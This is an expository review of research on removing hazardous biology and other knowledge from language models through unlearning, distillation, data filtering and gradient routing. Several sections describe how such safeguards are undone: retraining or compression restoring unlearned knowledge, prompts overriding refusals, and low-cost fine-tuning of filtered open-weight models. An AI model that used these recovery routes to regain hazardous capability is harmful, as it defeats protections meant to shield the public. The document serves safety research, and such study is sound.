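In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues first unlearned Korean from their bilingual model, then used that model to teach a student with random starting weights. The student later learned Korean much more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. Their explanation is that the teacher's weights still held Korean but its outputs no longer showed it, and the student learned only from the outputs.

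Imitation alone doesn't guarantee this result. The bilingual model in the earlier experiment imitated its target almost perfectly but kept its Korean ability because it started from its old weights. A teacher can also pass on what its own unlearning missed. In the arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% after entropy maximisation, and the RMU model's student was less resistant to relearning.

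The method *DUET* (2026) starts from a teacher that withholds answers only because its instructions tell it to, and trains that behaviour into a model's weights. On questions about Harry Potter, an attempt to override the instructions raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, but the trained model's only from 6.0 to 7.3. The trained model's refusal is harder to override, but a test based on prompts can't show whether knowledge of Harry Potter is gone from its weights.

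Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student begins with

starting weights = (1 − *m*) × unlearned weights + *m* × scaled random noise

The student keeps all the old weights when *m* is 0 and none when *m* is 1. A larger *m* made relearning slower, but the repair required more computation. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

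Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP material, but accuracy on the general MMLU test fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that its repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could use more text, but the results for realistic models remain much weaker than those for small ones.

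### Choosing where to change the weights

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that models had supposedly unlearned, and questioned whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training. Several methods from 2026 are meant to improve on this by choosing more carefully which parts of the model to change.

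In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) trace the problem to overlap between facts. They calculated the weight change that would make a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". It overlapped 84% with the change for other facts about capitals, but only 7–10% with the change for facts such as water containing hydrogen. Most of the change for Paris would therefore fall on parts of the model used for capitals in general, and retraining on any other capital would tend to undo it.

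The team found the same pattern with biology. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The strongest components for the unwanted text corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus". The top 50 also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. Earlier unlearning methods and retraining largely changed the same components. Those 50 received 33–41% of the measured weight change from unlearning and 34% from retraining.

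RepSelect shrinks the strongest components of the weight change before applying it. It multiplies each of the 512 components it treats by λ_min/λ, where λ is the component's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. It does this once for the layer's inputs and once for its outputs, so a component ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a hundredth of its size. What remains is mostly specific to the unwanted text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also emphasises the minor components of a model's representations.

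Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five datasets, stopping each method once it had changed the model's behavior on ordinary text by a fixed amount. They then retrained the models on related facts and tested them on others, much as Deeb and Roger did. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the right biology answer after retraining was 16.8% with no unlearning, 14.8% with NPO and 3.8% with RepSelect. With RepSelect, it had been 2.0% before retraining, so retraining restored little of the knowledge. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.0% to 63.8%. Across all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method.

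This is the strongest evidence so far that unlearning can outlast retraining, and it concerns knowledge from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger found hardest to remove. It doesn't show removal, though, because the study has no never-taught model, so nobody knows whether such a model would also score 3.8%. The limit on disturbance also meant that NPO had barely unlearned anything before retraining (13.7%, against 16.0% for the original). The comparison therefore shows that RepSelect is more selective, but it is little evidence of how well stronger unlearning with NPO would have withstood retraining. When the team greatly relaxed the limit, RepSelect's figure after retraining fell to 0.5%, but MMLU accuracy dropped by about 22 points.

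Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Distance Is Not Enough* by pruning, which sets individual weights to zero. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates its input, so they pruned weights that mattered much more for the unwanted text than for other text. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%, but retraining on harmless text raised it to 55.2%. Pruning lowered accuracy to 42.9%, and it was 41.7% after the same retraining. Pruning also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weaker if the retraining includes unwanted text, because that text activates the pruned weights' inputs again.

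### Surviving compression

Compressing a model can undo unlearning, as retraining can. Developers often compress a model before using it by rounding each weight to one of a few levels. With four bits per weight there are 16 levels, and rounding usually erases any change much smaller than the gap between levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that the typical changes made by existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap.

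Their method, MANSU, estimates which layers contribute most to the unwanted answers and changes only those layers, avoiding the weights most important for other text. It then enlarges any change that rounding would otherwise erase. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the part that protects other text.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP biology after compression | MMLU |
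|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Accuracy with MANSU fell further after compression, as intended, but so did accuracy with NPO, which had similar results otherwise. MANSU had less effect on Qwen-3-8B, lowering biology accuracy from 80.3% to 61.7%.

Sadhu and colleagues say that MANSU achieves "structural erasure" rather than behavioural suppression. Their evidence is a measure of how much each connection's estimated contribution to the answers has changed, which is 0 if nothing has changed and about 1 if the original pathway has collapsed. MANSU scored 1.14. But a simplified form of NPO scored 1.43 while reducing MMLU to 29.5%, so a badly damaged model can also score highly. The researchers therefore also check that activations elsewhere in the network have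 changed little, and MANSU passes. Even so, a collapsed pathway shows only that the model no longer reaches the answer in the same way. The model's 39% accuracy is also well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably still gives some of the answers without retraining. The main tests don't include retraining, which might bring back more.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Comparisons of many unlearning methods are less encouraging than the papers that introduced those methods. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Three changed almost nothing. Four, including gradient difference, lowered WMDP accuracy to about chance but badly damaged general ability. The other five lowered WMDP accuracy and mostly preserved performance on general text, but a fixed amount of retraining restored 6 to 30 percentage points of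 WMDP accuracy, including 27 for RMU.

Models treated with three of the four destructive methods went through the same retraining and regained about one point of accuracy at most. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute this to the collapse of the whole model, which could no longer answer questions of any kind. Judged by recovered accuracy alone, these methods would look like the most durable ones tested.

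Unlearning can also damage safe knowledge close to the unwanted subject, and this damage is harder to detect. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote 100 safe biology questions on topics next to WMDP's and tested two models on them before and after applying five unlearning methods. The models scored 98% and 100% before unlearning, and between 26% and 67% after. With RMU on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 47%, while MMLU fell from 59% to 58%. Only a small share of MMLU is about microbiology, so a large loss there barely affects the average.

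GPT-5.2 wrote these questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set but not the biology one, so some biology questions may be faulty. But faulty questions can't easily explain a 50-point drop on the same questions. A hospital microbiologist could find a model with that drop much less useful than its MMLU score suggests.

Unlearning methods with similar WMDP accuracy can differ in how much general knowledge they preserve. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods on Zephyr-7B until they all scored near chance on WMDP. Their MMLU scores ranged widely, with one at 53.5% and another, designed to resist relearning, at 41.4%.

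### How much of the recovered knowledge is genuine?

Some of the reported recoveries may be exaggerated. A small 2026 replication applied recovery tests to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B and checked both the options the models chose and the text they wrote. For two of the versions, RMU and a variant of it, the author read explanations for answers that had changed during the test. Only 40% and 47% contained reasoning that supported the right answer. Most of the rest contradicted the chosen answer or made no sense, and some gave the right option without supporting it. Versions unlearned with NPO wrote incoherent text for every question, even though one of them gained about 30 points on WMDP.

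This is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice scores as a measure of what an attacker would gain, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. RMU's biology accuracy had risen from 28% to 54%, and if 40% of that gain was genuine, about 10 points were real recovery. Even for questions the same models had answered correctly all along, only 60–63% of the explanations were coherent, so much of the incoherence came from damage done by unlearning. A model can retain a fact but be too damaged to explain it, and further training might repair that damage. The samples were small, and all six versions came from one base model.

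A recovery test can also overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning if the test itself supplies information. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring and limiting how much information a test adds, and reporting results in several question formats.

### Removal or one more layer

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning must remove information to be worth doing. Diamant and colleagues consider information only suppressed if any method can recover it. Lee, Foote and colleagues treat resistance to relearning as a matter of degree, which a developer can increase by using more computation. Atil and colleagues see a role for unlearning alongside alignment training, since unlearning weakens the internal representations behind toxic language and alignment training makes the model less likely to produce it.

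Much of the disagreement depends on what an attacker can do. In Diamant and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B with RMU applied, prompts designed to extract biology knowledge raised accuracy only from 25% to 28%. But retraining restored 27 points in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests of RMU on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. RMU might therefore add real protection to a model that people can reach only by sending it text, and very little to one they can download. Sondej and colleagues argue that suppression is not enough for open-weight models, or for closed ones whose developers let customers fine-tune them.

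The 2026 replication offers some support for treating unlearning as a separate layer. In the only version whose refusals could be switched off cleanly, switching them off brought back no measurable biology knowledge, so the refusal mechanism wasn't what was hiding it. But in another version, unlearning removed the existing refusal layer. The starting model refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests, and the unlearned model refused none of them.

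An extra layer of protection also has to demand enough effort from an attacker to justify the harm it does to legitimate users. Most studies report how much accuracy returns after a set amount of retraining, which is only a rough measure of that effort. A better measure is how much less effort an attacker needs to retrain the model than to teach the same material to a model that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues could make that comparison for Korean and arithmetic, but not for Gemma, because they had no version of it that had never learned the material.

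## What happens when hazardous material is left out of the training data?

Data filtering removes chosen material from the text before a model is trained on it. A developer would have to do this to make a version of Gemma that had never learned the WMDP material. Model B is the ideal case, in which the filter removes all of the hazardous material. A real filter has to search hundreds of millions of documents and will miss some of it.

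### How a filter works

The developer first estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* did this in two stages, starting with a word search because that takes little computing. The search checked all 410 million documents in the main training set against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of 15,231 biology papers released with WMDP. The second stage was a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It read only the documents that contained at least two of the listed terms, and gave each a score between 0 and 1.

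To filter out the WHO's founding date this way, a developer might list "WHO", "Geneva" and "World Health Assembly". If the software ignores capital letters, the blocklist would flag a review of a concert by The Who in Geneva, because it contains two of those terms. The classifier should then identify it as a music review and let it through.

The developer next chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter drops a document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues mostly used 0.0105, which is very strict. They also tried 0.5, at which the filter dropped only 0.94% of the main training documents.

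Dropping documents leaves less text to train on, which could lower a model's scores for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. The developer therefore replaces what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice. For one filter, they also added back documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of science about the same.

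The last step is to train two models with the same size and settings, one on the original text and one on the filtered text. Any large difference between them should then come from the missing material. The pair also includes a model that was never taught the material, which most studies of unlearning lack.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, which is little for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer with a finished model would have to pretrain a new one, and even the fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* required a $476,000 computing contract.

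### Two kinds of error

A filter can drop a harmless document or keep an unwanted one. In the WHO example, the blocklist would wrongly drop the concert review if the classifier didn't check it first. It would wrongly keep a diplomat's biography that says the United Nations opened a health agency in 1948, because the biography contains none of the listed terms.

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted papers in a test but also flagged many harmless ones. Its terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so it could flag an article about how vaccines work. The problem was much worse on ordinary web text. The team used a language model to check about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and the model classified only about 8,500 as containing the unwanted biology. A filter that relied on the blocklist alone would therefore drop nearly eight harmless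 web documents for each unwanted one.

The 98% figure is probably too high for the web as a whole. The test consisted mainly of scientific papers like those the terms came from, along with versions rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. A forum post that describes the same material in everyday words might contain none of the listed terms.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more hazardous text but also removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues write in their account of the project that the experiments made them worry more about removing too little than too much. They had dropped nearly a tenth of the training text with little effect on most general tests.

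### The Deep Ignorance models

All the models had 6.9 billion weights. The "strong" filter dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped 4.96%. An "extra-weak" filter used the classifier with the 0.5 threshold in both stages. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations for harmful content, to the unfiltered model.

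EleutherAI, the open research group that led the project, published the scores in the table on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, its page for the unfiltered model. The first biology column uses the team's more robust set of WMDP questions, and in the second the model doesn't see the list of options. Guessing scores 25% on both. General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

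| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |

The model trained with the strong filter scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but 10.4 points above chance when they were shown. The unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above chance with the options shown, so the filter removed only 42% of the advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking shortcuts or general biology knowledge, and some from documents the filter missed.

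A filtered model might also do badly because its training text contained fewer exam-style questions. To check, the team gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on the biology test, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

The extra-weak filter achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in biology scores, averaged over the two tests, while removing only about a ninth as many documents in the main stage and a fifth as many in the final one. Most of the additional documents the strong filter removed were probably harmless.

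General ability hardly changed. The weak-filter model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, on which scores varied a lot between models, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improved the model. A more serious problem is that the team's separate test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. Diamant and colleagues found that unlearning did the most damage in subjects next to the unwanted one, and these results provide little evidence about whether filtering does the same.

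### Retraining the filtered models

The circuit-breaking model scored lower than the filtered models when the answer options were shown, but it lost this advantage with further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers, including the papers the test questions were based on. Every model's biology score rose. The circuit-breaking model soon returned to about the level of the unfiltered model, while the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. The team estimates that filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after pretraining.

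They then repeated the training with ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking again wore off quickly, although the text was not about the biology that had been filtered out. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

The Wikipedia result is better evidence of what the weights contained, because general encyclopedia articles teach a model very little virology. The knowledge that returned in the circuit-breaking model must therefore have been in its weights already, and the filtered models seem to have had little such knowledge to recover.

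Data filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than either did alone. For example, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, and circuit breaking made that harder.

The team also rewrote the biology papers to contain errors and mixed them into the final stage of pretraining, hoping to replace missing knowledge with false beliefs. This failed, and often raised the biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test.

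O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance to tampering rather than robustness, since they expect enough good training data to overcome any filter. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to make.

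### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They trained models in pairs and drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

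They tried six ways of scoring documents and compared them on harmful and harmless samples written by a language model. Each method got a score that reflects both the harmful samples it missed and the harmless ones it flagged, with 1 being perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried using it to recheck the documents that the small model had flagged.

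The second check made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting text answered the hazardous questions slightly more accurately than models trained on unfiltered text. The team suggests that real documents differ from the artificial samples, and that written instructions may not capture what makes a document harmful. A classifier's score on test documents therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a filter.

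The team chose the small model alone, with a threshold of 0.939. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or harmless science. Guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. The loss was 2.9 of the 8.7 points:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the loss could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

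The unfiltered model had very little hazardous knowledge. If it guessed whenever it couldn't answer a question, its score of 33.7% means that it could answer about 12% of the questions, and the filtered model could answer about 8%. By comparison, Yi-34B answered three-quarters of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The experiment shows that a filter can selectively reduce hazardous knowledge, but not how much would remain in a model that would otherwise have learned much more. Chen, Tucker and colleagues also left retraining for future work.

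### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long, useful article because of one unwanted paragraph or keep both. Models can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages, so they filtered individual tokens in their experiments with medical text.

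Their classifier reads the words on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security. They tried two ways of filtering. In the first, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in ordinary biology less than filtering whole documents did.

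Filtering also became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Rathi and Radford measured this by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used for the largest model with hidden tokens, and about one-thirtieth of that used for the largest model with document filtering. The gap widens with size because unfiltered models improve faster at medicine as they grow than filtered ones do.

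The figure of 7,000 is rougher than it looks. At the settings Rathi and Radford describe, their smallest model would have used about 1/900 as much compute as their largest, so the estimate seems to extend the trend to models smaller than any they trained. The estimate also concerns an entire field with a distinctive vocabulary, while hazardous information is a much smaller category, closely mixed with legitimate science that a developer wants to keep.

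Even the best classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding a few more random errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold can compensate for these errors by removing more text, both hazardous and harmless. A large enough model can then relearn ordinary subjects from the text that remains, although the strictest filters made the models worse in general. Rathi and Radford also warn that very large models might learn dangerous material from the few examples that the filter misses.

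They also tested retraining, by counting how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much text, and the one with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much. Document filtering had a far smaller advantage here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of recovery, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But a developer can't assume that every filter will take ten times as much retraining to undo as unlearning does.

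Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a kind of unlearning to pretraining. They trained models on filtered text, interspersed with steps that raised the loss on medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. Good filtering leaves little knowledge to remove, so the extra steps probably worked mainly by making the model slower to learn medicine, and the 20-fold difference doesn't measure how much less medicine its weights contained.

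### Protein models

The least encouraging results for filtering come from models trained on proteins instead of prose. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to study and design proteins, and the developers usually release the weights.

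Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They didn't need a classifier to find viral proteins, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries), while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

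Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced the benefit of larger models for viral proteins but not for ordinary ones. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the rankings were compared with laboratory results, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect. For ordinary proteins, the correlation was about 0.23 higher in the largest model than in the smallest, with or without filtering. For viral proteins, the gain was 0.196 without filtering and only 0.071 with it. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering hurt larger models more.

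The wider filters had diminishing returns, as in *Deep Ignorance*. In models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but worsened predictions of viral sequences only 1.6 times as much. The effect also varied by virus family, and a single family accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost predictive ability in one of the largest models. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

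Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than half a percent as much data as the original training. For the largest model, the most expensive case cost $47 to $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but can be undone by someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

### Why a filtered model can still learn

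The protein results don't show that filtering failed to keep the information out, because a model with no trace of a fact in its weights still has the general abilities it needs to learn that fact. If someone trains Model B on articles that say the WHO dates from 1948, gradient descent will store the date just as it did in Model A. The date then comes from the new articles, and Model B met Deeb and Roger's definition of removal until the retraining began.

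If hazardous facts were filtered out of a model's training data, a person who wants to get them from the model has to supply them first. If the model learned the facts and they were only suppressed, training it on some of them can bring back others, and sometimes training on almost any text is enough.

The protection this provides depends on how hard the missing material is to find. Protein sequences are in public databases, sorted by organism, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of collecting them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 in computing if a suitable dataset were available. That figure is uncertain because it is based on O'Brien and colleagues' retraining, after which the filtered models had still not caught up.

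The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 13 billion billion operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion to recover. O'Brien and colleagues may have stopped retraining before their models would have recovered too.

There are also reasons to expect language models to recover more slowly than protein models. A protein model retrained on sequences directly practices the task it is tested on. A language model that reads scientific papers must also learn to use their contents to answer questions, which usually requires seeing the same knowledge in several forms. In addition, all proteins obey the same chemistry, so a protein model can apply some of what it learned from other organisms to viruses. A filtered model regained part of its ability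 on viral proteins when the team trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral ones. Wikipedia text had no such effect on the biology scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

This transfer was limited, however. When a filter removed only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, which suggests they needed data from a family to do well on it. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging because it means controlling access to the data could help.

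It is unclear whether filtering will be more durable in larger models. The larger protein models needed more retraining, even as a share of their original training, but in Rathi and Radford's language models that share fell with size. Neither study tested a model with more than 3 billion weights, and *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size.

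## Can hazardous knowledge be confined to a part of the model that is then taken out?

Instead of filtering out documents, a developer could train on all of them but control which weights each one changes. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this, called gradient routing, in 2024. The developer reserves some of the network's weights for a chosen subject, lets text on that subject change only those weights, and deletes them when training ends.

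Suppose Model A's developer had reserved a few neurons in each layer for facts about international bodies. When the model is trained on "The WHO dates from 1948", all its weights help to predict the next word, but the training algorithm changes only the weights of the reserved neurons. The date should therefore be stored in those neurons, and deleting them would leave a model close to Model B.

Other researchers search for knowledge in a finished model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a factual prediction, then suppresses or amplifies the most important ones. This works best if a fact is stored in a few identifiable places, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Gradient routing avoids the search because the developer decides where the knowledge will go before the model learns it. But the developer has to pretrain a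 new model, as with data filtering.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version called selective gradient masking to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, whose own software sorts articles by topic; biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology.

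For biology articles, the algorithm calculates a change for every weight but applies only the changes to the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. It trains the whole network as usual on the remaining articles.

The team deleted the reserved weights and compared the model with two trained on filtered text. The narrow filter had removed only biology articles, while the wide one had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as these models do. A figure of 95%, for example, means an ordinary model would do as well after 5% of its training. A negative figure means the tested model did better than the ordinary one.

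| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter did. It damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects less than the wide filter did, but much more than the narrow filter did. It also made the model slightly worse at general subjects, whereas the filtered models improved because the computing saved on biology was used to train them on other articles.

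The team then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other articles until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology. The narrow-filter model needed 85 million. The wide-filter and masked models each needed 92 million, equivalent to about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in Wikipedia.

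This is fairly good evidence of removal, because the filtered models serve as controls trained on little or no biology, and the masked model relearned it no faster than they did. The evidence isn't complete, though, because when the team matched the masked model and the narrow-filter model for general ability, the masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

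### Tolerance of labelling errors

An article about a disease may explain a good deal of biology but carry the label "medicine". A narrow filter leaves it in the training data, and the model learns from it. Masking is less affected by such errors because the reserved weights tend to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled text on their subject.

To measure this, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. The share that had leaked into the remaining weights was

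965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

By this measure, a filter that missed the same text would leak 100%. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

Leakage is probably low because labelled Spanish text first makes the reserved weights good at Spanish, and unlabelled Spanish text then builds on what those weights have learned. The reserved weights did receive much larger updates from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so size alone can't explain the low leakage. The team suspects that the direction of the updates also matters.

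Spanish is an easy case because it shares few words with English. The team also chose the unlabelled stories at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as forum posts in everyday language. If the labelled examples contain nothing similar, the reserved weights may not absorb the missed text.

### GRAM and its 16 configurations

In principle, selective gradient masking gives a developer two models, one from before the deletion and one from after. In the main Wikipedia experiment, however, even the model from before the deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model would be after 15% of its training. Hospitals and vaccine laboratories would need a model that is better at biology than that.

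Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to make both versions useful. The team, mostly from the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, called the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds a small group of neurons, a module, to every feed-forward layer for each restricted subject. With four subjects, a layer computes

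output = *E*₀(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*)

where *x* is the incoming activations, *E*₀ is the general part and *E*₁ to *E*₄ are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴, or 16, configurations from one training run. The published results cover those with no module on, one on, or all four on.

The team scored performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match it, so a score of 1 means performing as well as the ordinary model. They began with a small model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules.

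| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never read about, probably because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words as any other children's story. The important result is that GRAM closely matches filtering. Entropy maximisation, an unlearning method, looked only a little worse at first, but retraining brought back nearly all the knowledge it had seemed to remove.

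The next model had 800 million weights and was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It was also trained on about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance hardly changed. When models were retrained on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, GRAM limited the recovery of that knowledge about as well as filtering did, while entropy maximisation mostly failed to limit it.

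Deleting the virology module may still leave some virology knowledge in the general weights. Anthropic describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text, but in the 800-million-weight experiment they were frozen only about half the time, a deliberate compromise between general performance and thorough removal. In the story experiments, letting the general weights learn from every restricted story instead of none raised general performance from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised performance on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

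A simpler method did as well as GRAM in the main tests. The developer trains the general model on filtered text, freezes it, and then teaches each restricted subject to a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The public version is the filtered model without the adapters, so nothing can have leaked into it from them. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because the adapters interfered with one another, and when labels were missing. With half the labels removed at random, performance on the restricted subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors as a question for future work.

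They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models.

Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but the test was easier for them because the team retrained every model on the same half a million tokens. That was about 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's original training, but only about 0.2% for the largest. The results therefore don't show how well a large model would resist retraining on a proportionate amount of text.

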